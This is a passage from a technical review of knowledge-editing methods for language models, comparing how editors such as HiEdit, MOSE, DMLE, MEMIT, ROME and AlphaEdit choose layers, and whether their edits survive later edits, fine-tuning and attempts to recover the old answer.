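Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HiEdit*, argue that different facts belong in different layers, and train an auxiliary network to choose the layers for each fact. HiEdit extends RLEdit, an editor that trains a hypernetwork by reinforcement learning on long sequences of edits. For zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, RLEdit changes one matrix in each of 12 layers, 11 to 15 and 18 to 24. HiEdit's auxiliary network takes a fact's gradients at these layers as input and selects six of them. The network's training reward is the difference between the results of updating the chosen layers and of updating all 12.

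Yangfan Wang and colleagues applied 8,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 one at a time. The last column below gives retention, which is the average of efficacy and generalisation on the earliest edits, measured at the end of the sequence. Every row uses a hypernetwork with MEND's design.

| Layers edited for each fact | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 (RLEdit) | 80.1 | 78.7 | 27.0 | 63.4 |
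| Six with the largest gradients | 74.6 | 72.8 | 23.3 | 58.9 |
| Six at random, when editing only | 81.0 | 79.4 | 30.3 | 69.7 |
| Six at random, in training and editing | 80.1 | 78.3 | 33.6 | 68.0 |
| Six chosen by HiEdit | 83.6 | 81.9 | 41.8 | 73.7 |

Editing six random layers instead of all 12 raised retention by 6.3 points, and learned selection added another four. More than half of the gain therefore came from editing fewer layers per fact, regardless of which ones. A likely reason is that each layer receives half as many updates, so later edits overwrite less of what earlier ones wrote.

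The published comparison with random selection makes learned selection look more effective than a like-for-like comparison would. The text describes all the hypernetworks in that comparison as MEND-style, but HiEdit's scores match those of a MALMEN-based design. With those scores, HiEdit leads the better random version by 5.4 points in retention and 14.8 in specificity. With matching designs, it leads by 4.0 and about 8 points.

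Retention is again the more reliable measure, because HiEdit's specificity of 41.8% is higher than the unedited model's 38.6%. As with DOW-KE, editing may have improved the model's answers to questions of this type.

Choosing the layers with the largest gradients did worse than choosing at random. This agrees with the weak WikiBio result for the new answer's gradient in GPT-2 XL, and suggests that a large gradient alone is a poor reason to edit a layer.

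HiEdit's choices vary less than one would expect from the argument for per-fact selection. Over 2,000 facts, it picked layer 13 more than 88% of the time, whereas random selection would pick it half the time. It favoured layers 20 and 24 for facts about singers' voices and layers 14 and 15 for facts about causes of death, but this comparison used only 32 examples.

The benefit also varied between tests. On CounterFact in Llama 3, the best versions of HiEdit and RLEdit were within about a point of each other on every score when the test compared only the probabilities of two answers. When the right answer had to be the model's top prediction, HiEdit led by 3.7 points in efficacy and by about two points in both generalisation and retention. On zsRE in Gemma 2 9B, HiEdit raised efficacy by 13 points and retention by 11. The random-selection test used only Llama 3 and zsRE, so we don't know how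 much of the larger gain in Gemma came from choosing the right layers.

### Selection by activation

MOSE, the editor introduced in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, selects layers with a formula instead of a trained network. For one fact, the rule amounts to choosing the layer with the smallest value of

‖r‖ / (‖W‖ ‖k‖)

where r is the change in output that the edit needs at that layer, k is the key and W is the output matrix. If nothing else needed protection, ‖r‖/‖k‖ would be the length of the smallest weight change that could produce r. MOSE therefore looks for the layer where this change is smallest relative to the existing weights. Like LGA, the rule leaves out the preservation matrix, so it may select a layer where the key is long but resembles the keys of many other facts.

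For a batch, the formula combines all the facts and selects one layer for them. In the MOSE experiments with batches of ten, it therefore selected a layer for each batch rather than for each fact.

MOSE then edits the chosen layer and the layers immediately before and after it. It multiplies each layer's W by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates the layer's outputs without changing their lengths. If an edit requires a longer output than the present one, rotating a single layer cannot produce it, but the other two layers could supply some of the difference. This might explain why adding the neighbouring layers improved the results in the MOSE ablation.

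That ablation compared the selected layer only with ROME's preset layer, so it doesn't show that changing the layer from batch to batch is better than always using the same well-chosen layer.

### Different layers for formulas and examples

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, edited 200 rules from mathematics and physics, each as a formula, a description and a worked example. One edit changes the formula for the geometric mean of a and b from √(ab) to √(a + b), so the edited model should give 5 for 16 and 9.

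Causal tracing located formulas and descriptions in earlier layers than worked examples. In GPT-J, the peaks were at layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions and 13 to 15 for examples. In Llama 3, they were at layers 7 to 9 and 15 to 16, respectively. The proposed editor, DMLE, therefore makes one shared update to the early layers for formulas and descriptions, and a separate update to the middle layers for examples.

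Yating Wang and colleagues compared DMLE with versions that used the usual fixed block for all three forms. In the table, "examples" is the score for applying the edited rule to numbers, and "consistency" is the score for reproducing the rule across all three forms. Another language model graded the answers.

| Method | Examples, Qwen2-7B | Consistency, Qwen2-7B | Examples, Llama 3 | Consistency, Llama 3 |
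|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, each form on its own | 39.9 | 19.6 | 26.6 | 12.4 |
| Fixed block, three separate updates | 50.6 | 82.5 | 35.5 | 42.3 |
| Fixed block, one joint update | 51.4 | 84.3 | 37.3 | 43.0 |
| Layers by form, three separate updates | 63.9 | 84.9 | 40.4 | 44.3 |
| DMLE | 64.6 | 87.6 | 41.2 | 45.9 |

Across four models, DMLE improves consistency by an average of 50 points over the strongest competing method. Little of this gain comes from the choice of layers. In Qwen2, consistency rose from 19.6% to 82.5% while the edits stayed in a fixed block, probably because the model received all three forms of the rule. Moving the separate updates to different layers then added only 2.4 points in Qwen2 and two in Llama 3.

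The choice of layers mattered more for worked examples, where it added 13.3 points in Qwen2 and 4.9 in Llama 3. Updates in the same block can interfere with one another, so this gain may come from moving one of them elsewhere rather than from matching each form to its traced layers. Editing formulas in the middle layers and examples in the early ones would separate these explanations. The comparison of layer choices also leaves out specificity, so it can't show whether editing a second group of layers disturbs more unrelated knowledge.

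### Whether the findings conflict

Golden Layers suggests that choosing layers for each fact is unnecessary, and HiEdit suggests that it helps, but the results are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Golden Layers defines each fact's best layer by efficacy after a single edit, and on that measure there is little room to improve on a good fixed layer. HiEdit's clearest gains are in retention and specificity after thousands of edits.

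The editors also differ. R-ROME calculates a change to one layer's output matrix, while HiEdit's trained networks change matrices in the first step of the MLP at several layers. The model may matter too, since the gap between fixed and per-fact layers on zsRE was larger in Gemma 3 than in Llama 2, and HiEdit gained more in Gemma 2 than in Llama 3.

More importantly, neither HiEdit nor MOSE was compared with the best fixed set of layers. RLEdit edits all 12 candidate layers, and the random versions of HiEdit change layers from one edit to the next. The evidence from LOKI has the same weakness. Eskandar and colleagues compared its per-fact choices with AlphaEdit's fixed layers, but a different fixed set might have suited LOKI better.

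To test whether choosing layers for each fact helps, researchers could retrain the editor to use only the six layers that HiEdit selects most often, then repeat the 8,000 edits. If retention stayed near 74%, the network would have found a good fixed set, and choosing layers for each fact would add nothing. Until someone runs this test, trying layers directly on a sample of facts is the best-supported way to choose them for an editor like MEMIT, provided that the ranking also limits side effects.

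### Which methods divide a residual

Most of these methods decide where to write without deciding how several layers should share one change.

| Method | Layers it edits | How the layers share the change |
|---|---|---|
| Park and Jo's search | One block of four for all facts | MEMIT's even split of the remaining residual |
| Golden layers with R-ROME | One layer for all facts | No division, since one layer makes the whole change |
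| HiEdit | Half of the candidate layers, chosen for each fact | No division, since trained networks produce a separate update for each layer |
| MOSE | A selected layer and its two neighbours | The selection rule sets no shares |
| DMLE | One group for each kind of content | Separate updates for the two groups, probably with MEMIT's split within each |

An editor that chose a single layer for each fact would divide the batch among layers instead of dividing each fact's residual. With MEMIT, a batch of 100 facts goes through all five layers of a block, and each layer supplies part of every edit. Under this scheme, a layer might instead make the whole change for 20 facts. The editor would need no divisor, and each layer would store fewer facts. But no later layer would make up for a shortfall, so a fact with a low realisation ratio at its chosen layer would need a second pass or a larger request.

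## Whether spread edits last and what becomes of the old fact

A successful edit may not last. Later edits may overwrite it, fine-tuning for another task may weaken it, or the old answer may return because the weights still encode it. Most studies of these problems compare complete editing methods, so it is hard to tell how much dividing an edit among several layers affects the results.

### Forgetting under later edits

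In *Model Editing at Scale*, Gupta and colleagues applied CounterFact edits to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL one at a time and kept retesting the earlier ones. At first, each model slowly lost earlier edits and usually some of its ability on ordinary language tasks, which they call gradual forgetting. Then it abruptly forgot nearly all the edits made so far and became almost unusable, which they call catastrophic forgetting.

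GPT-J began to collapse after about 1,400 edits with MEMIT, compared with 100 to 1,000 with ROME. It also lost about a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME. Under MEMIT, GPT-J kept its scores on ordinary tasks, but GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before it collapsed.

A single ROME edit could break a model. When Gupta and colleagues retried each fact at which ROME had failed as the first edit to a fresh model, the model broke again. The edited layer's weights moved about 400 times as far from their original values as after a normal edit. MEMIT's collapses did not recur in the same test. Gupta and colleagues suggest that putting a whole change into one layer makes the model less stable.

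Another possible explanation is the difference between the two update equations. For one fact and the same requested change, ROME's weight change is (1 + ρ)/ρ times as large as MEMIT's, or 101 times at ρ = 0.01. A fact with a very low ρ could therefore wreck a model under ROME, while MEMIT would fail to write it, however many layers it used. ROME's inconsistent computation of the edited key, which R-ROME later corrected, may also contribute. To isolate the effect of spreading, one would need to run MEMIT's equation on a single layer through the same sequence of edits.

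*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast. ROME's retention of earlier edits fell to zero within 25 edits on both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, while MEMIT on GPT-J retained all of them at every recorded checkpoint. The paper links this to MEMIT spreading its edits across layers, but here too the methods also use different equations.

Two results from earlier sections suggest that spreading an edit over more layers does not by itself make it last. MEMIT nearly broke Llama 3 within 2,000 edits even though it spread each edit over five layers, and storing the keys of earlier batches prevented this while editing the same layers. HiEdit's retention also rose when it changed six layers per fact instead of 12.

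### Excessive targets and growing weights

In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) trace the damage to two features of locate-then-edit methods. The first is that the search for the target vector continues long after the new answer has become the most probable one. Unedited models gave facts learned in pretraining an average probability of 39% to 52%, while edited facts reached 65% to 99%, depending on the model and method. They propose stopping the search once the new answer is the top prediction in every context used, which also cuts the time per edit by 39% to 76%.

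The second feature is growth in the norm of the edited matrices (the square root of the sum of their squared entries). After 10,000 edits to layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3, in batches of 100, the norms had grown more than tenfold with MEMIT and doubled with AlphaEdit. Because the residual stream is the sum of all modules' outputs, much longer outputs from a few layers outweigh the others. Layer 8's MLP accounted for about 1% of the combined length of these outputs before editing, 7% after editing with AlphaEdit and almost 40% after editing with MEMIT. With MEMIT, the five edited layers together accounted for 85%.

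Gupta and colleagues limit this growth by adding a term to MEMIT's objective that penalizes large weight changes. The penalty adds a multiple of the identity matrix to the matrix that MEMIT inverts. This restrains the update most along directions that are rare in ordinary text, where the preservation matrix C has little effect. They call the combination of early stopping and the norm penalty ENCORE. The table gives CounterFact scores after 10,000 edits.

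| Version of MEMIT | Efficacy, Llama 2 | Generalisation, Llama 2 | Specificity, Llama 2 | Efficacy, Llama 3 | Generalisation, Llama 3 | Specificity, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.0 | 64.7 | 61.0 | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 |
| Early stopping | 88.4 | 70.8 | 65.9 | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 |
| Norm penalty | 90.9 | 81.3 | 59.7 | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 |
| Both (ENCORE) | 92.6 | 82.6 | 60.4 | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 |

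Each change acts on a supposed cause, so the fact that both helped supports the explanation. ENCORE also kept scores on six general tasks close to the original level. But specificity stayed near 60%, against about 90% for the unedited Llama 3, so the edits still damaged neighbouring facts. The MEMIT equation in this study has no term for the keys of earlier batches, so some of the tenfold growth may come from updates repeatedly overwriting one another. AlphaEdit stores those keys, and its norms grew much less.

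Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain why the growth can accelerate. Suppose an update makes the key k return exactly v′ instead of v, and C is the identity matrix. Then

‖W′‖² = ‖W‖² + (‖v′‖² − ‖v‖²) / ‖k‖²

The update replaces only the part of W that acts on k, so the norm of W grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. In their measurements, the new values also lengthened as W grew, and this feedback made the growth roughly exponential. A 0.05% gain in ‖W‖² per edit would multiply the norm by about 12 over 10,000 edits. In MEMIT edits of Llama 3 and GPT-J, the logarithm of the norm rose in nearly a straight line.

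MEMIT caps the edit residual at a fraction of the current state's length, so the cap rises with that length and doesn't break this loop. Mingda Liu and colleagues instead rescale every new value to the typical length of such values in the unedited model. After 20,877 single CounterFact edits to Llama 3, efficacy was 98.0% with rescaling, 66.3% with AlphaEdit and 51.0% with MEMIT. They report no clear degradation with their method, but specificity fell from 89.8% to 60.4%.

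### Norm growth in one layer and in several

The same formula gives a rough estimate of what spreading does. Suppose n layers have keys of equal length, and each adds r/n to the value it returned before. The sum of their squared norms then grows by

(2⟨v̄, r⟩ + ‖r‖²/n) / ‖k‖²

where v̄ is the average of the old values. Spreading divides only the second term by n. If r is at right angles to the old values, five layers together grow by a fifth as much as a single layer would, and each one grows by a twenty-fifth as much. Slower growth could postpone a collapse, but the feedback loop remains, and MEMIT's norms grew tenfold even though it spread every edit over five layers.

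Direct measurements confirm only that norms grow whether edits change one layer or several. In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with four methods. ROME changed one layer, MEMIT and PMET changed five or six, and MEND changed three. The norms rose throughout with every method. Because the methods also differ in their equations and targets, comparing their growth rates would not isolate the effect of spreading.

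Ordinary fine-tuning also raised the norms, but in all layers together and without obvious harm. Gupta and colleagues therefore attribute the damage to an imbalance between the edited layers and the rest of the model. After 2,000 ROME edits to layer 17 of GPT-2 XL, the residual stream at layer 40 had shrunk to almost half its original length. Simple classifiers that could identify which layer of the original model an activation came from also began to confuse the layers. Editing five of the 48 layers instead of one would still leave the edited layers out of balance with most of the model.

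Norm growth is unlikely to be the whole cause. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* that general abilities depend heavily on a weight matrix's dominant singular directions, the ones along which it stretches its input most. Repeated edits disrupted these directions, and the disruption closely tracked the loss of both edits and general abilities. Anand's random weight changes were the same size as MEMIT's but did little damage, which also suggests that direction matters.

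The ranking of methods also varies with the model. Anand made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B in three separate runs. MMLU accuracy fell from 62.8% to between 57% and 61% with MEMIT, but to 25%, 28% and 52% with AlphaEdit, which had protected Llama 3 better.

### Survival after fine-tuning

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited several models and then fine-tuned them on commonsense questions unrelated to the edits. They compared full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices, and DoRA, a variant of LoRA. The table gives efficacy for 1,000 zsRE edits. For MEND, the results cover only DoRA.

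| Model | Editor | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-J | MEND | 68.3 | | 49.8 | |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 24.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEND | 66.6 | | 48.9 | |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 10.2 |
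| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 24.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | MEND | 71.2 | | 53.0 | |

After fine-tuning with DoRA, MEMIT kept 86% of its original efficacy on GPT-J, 58% on GPT-2 XL and 90% on Llama 2, where few of its edits had worked before fine-tuning. AlphaEdit kept 82%, 59% and 55%, and MEND kept about 74% on all three models. Larger batches of edits lost more efficacy. With 10,000 edits to GPT-J, fine-tuning with LoRA reduced MEMIT's efficacy from 96.6% to 66.5% and AlphaEdit's from 89.8% to 50.0%.

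MEMIT and AlphaEdit both spread their edits, so spreading can't explain the difference between them. Cheng and colleagues point to AlphaEdit's use of directions that ordinary text rarely activates, where fine-tuning can change the weights without penalty. But the lack of a penalty doesn't itself change the weights, and the gradient is also close to zero in directions that the training text doesn't use. LoRA could still disturb these directions, because one of its two matrices starts with random values and responds to inputs in every direction.

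Cheng and colleagues also counted the individual edits that went from success to failure, but these counts are hard to reconcile with the efficacy scores. For 10,000 CounterFact edits made to GPT-J with MEMIT, they report that 22.4% went from success to failure after LoRA fine-tuning, yet efficacy fell by only 4.8 points. New successes could not have made up the difference, because 99.1% of the edits had already succeeded before fine-tuning.

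*On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) provides the closest comparison between editing one layer and editing several. Wen and Zhang edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL and removed text related to those facts from the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, fewer of MEMIT's edits to layers 3 to 8 survived than ROME's edits to layer 6. They attribute this to batch size, because MEMIT wrote ten facts at once and ROME wrote one. The result therefore doesn't show that spreading edits across layers makes them fragile, but it doesn't support the idea that spreading protects them either.

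After fine-tuning on 100,000 instruction examples, Llama 3 retained 37.4% of the edits made with ROME, 63.4% of those made by ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, and 81.5% of those made with MALMEN, which edited six late layers. It also retained between 82% and 83% of the unedited facts, so MALMEN's edits were about as durable as facts from pretraining. MALMEN's advantage over ROME may not be due only to the number of layers it edits, because the two methods also differ in training, equation and depth.

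### Fine-tuning only some of the layers

If an edit existed only in the weights that the editor changed, fine-tuning the other layers should leave it intact. Cheng and colleagues tested this on Llama 2, using AlphaEdit to edit facts from CounterFact.

| Layers fine-tuned | Efficacy, 100 edits | Efficacy, 1,000 edits | Generalisation, 1,000 edits | Specificity, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 100.0 | 95.8 | 72.4 |
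| All | 98.0 | 90.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 |
| Edited layers only | 66.0 | 57.8 | 61.0 | 79.5 |
| Other layers only | 72.0 | 60.3 | 54.4 | 80.3 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning either group alone removes more edits than fine-tuning everything, because each layer then has to change more. However, the efficacy scores they give for fine-tuning all layers (98.00% and 90.55%) are identical to GPT-2 XL's scores after DoRA in the paper's main results, where Llama 2's scores are 61.0% and 56.9%. If the comparison used the wrong model's figures, fine-tuning part of the model removed about as many edits as fine-tuning all of it, or slightly fewer.

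Edits were lost even when only the other layers changed, and that result doesn't depend on that comparison. Earlier layers help produce the key that triggers an edit, and later ones turn the edited state into an answer, so changes to either can disable an edit whose own weights are intact. The rise in specificity suggests that the edits weakened, since a broken model would have scored nearer 50%.

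Wen and Zhang obtained a more encouraging result with single-layer edits, which they made at layer 10 of GPT-2 XL with ROME. They then fine-tuned five neighbouring layers at a time. Retention was lowest when those five layers were centred on layer 10 and higher when they excluded it. When only the layers after 40 were fine-tuned, edited facts survived as well as unedited ones. The two studies differ in model, editor and number of edits, but the distance between the edited and fine-tuned layers may explain much of the contrast, since Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned every layer outside the edited block, including its immediate neighbours. Protecting a spread edit by freezing layers would also mean freezing the whole block, which leaves fewer layers to fine-tune.

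When fine-tuning removes an edit, the old answer rarely returns. GPT-2 XL originally completed "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with "Microsoft", with a probability of 26%. ROME changed the answer to "Apple", with a probability of 99%. After two passes through the fine-tuning data, the most probable answer was "Intel", and "Microsoft" was not among the top three. Wen and Zhang interpret such results as a sign that ROME erases the previous knowledge well.

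### Recovering the old answer

*One Mask to Rule Them All* reaches the opposite conclusion about ROME and extends it to MEMIT. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues base this partly on a breakdown of each answer's final score. The contributions of MEMIT's edited MLPs changed only modestly, while attention modules in later layers strongly amplified the new answer.

The amplification spiked mainly in layers 25 to 35 of GPT-2 XL and layers 17 to 22 of Llama 3.2 3B. MLPs after the layer ROME edited showed broadly the same pattern for the old and new answers. Holmov and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model continues to process the old fact.

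They call the spike "overattention" and argue that it suppresses the old answer. The measurement alone doesn't establish this, because attention modules normally carry information from the subject to the end of the prompt. Their contribution would rise even if they attended to the subject as before but carried an edited vector.

Stronger evidence comes from trying to undo the edits. Holmov and colleagues trained a mask that sets some entries of an edited weight matrix to zero. The training rewarded a higher probability for the old answer than for the new one, penalised masks that removed more than 10% of the entries, and kept the model's predictions close to the original model's. For MEMIT, they wrote 1,000 facts in one batch and trained the mask on only the last edited layer. They then tested it on a model with 1,000 different edits.

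| Model | Editor | Entries removed from the layer | Old answer preferred, before mask | Old answer preferred, after mask | Same top prediction as the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 10.0 | 0.2 | 82 | 77 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 4.5 | 7.2 | 74 | 78 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ROME | 10.0 | 0.0 | 79 | 72 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MEMIT | 8.8 | 0.2 | 78 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ROME | 15.3 | 1.7 | 68 | 66 |
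| Qwen2.5 7B | MEMIT | 7.9 | 0.0 | 70 | 60 |

The mask came from other facts, so it can't contain the old answers it recovers, although answers that occur in both sets give it some help. Most of the information needed to prefer the old answer must therefore have remained in the model. The old answer came back about as often after MEMIT's multi-layer edits as after ROME's single-layer edits, so spreading an edit over several layers is not evidence that the old association is gone.

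The percentages may overstate the recovery. Preferring the old answer means only that it became more probable than the new one. Matching the unedited model's top prediction is a stricter test, but that prediction was not always the true fact. In GPT-2 XL, the old answers had an average probability of only about 5% before editing. The mask also did some damage in Llama 3.2, where perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 9.5 to 10.8 after MEMIT's edits and then to 12.5 with the mask.

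Holmov and colleagues conclude that different edits share a common mechanism. For MEMIT, the layers' unequal contributions offer a simpler explanation of why changing one layer can be enough to reverse an edit. In Wei Liu and colleagues' measurements on Llama 3, the five layers together closed 64% of the gap to the target, with the last layer contributing 33 percentage points. Disabling the last layer's contribution would remove about half of the edit, which might be enough to bring back the old answer. Restoring that layer's original weights without a trained mask would test this.

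The test of whether the masked weights are necessary covers only ROME. With the mask in place during editing, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. The result could differ for MEMIT, because its other layers might compensate for the masked one.

Other ways of changing a fact can also leave the old one behind. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites earlier work that recovered supposedly deleted facts from hidden states and through rephrased questions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that a model updated by continued fine-tuning could give the new answer but, when asked to verify answers, accept both the old and new ones as correct.

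Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, try to undo chosen edits without the original model. They build on a finding that removing an edited matrix's dominant singular directions moves the model's answers back towards what they were before editing. Removing those directions completely also destroys edits that someone may want to keep. After complete removal from GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, the model agreed with its edited version on only 21% of the facts meant to stay edited. Jiang and colleagues instead learn which entries of the singular vectors to shrink, which raised agreement to 74%. For edits spread across layers by MEMIT, they repeat the procedure at each edited layer, starting with the deepest.
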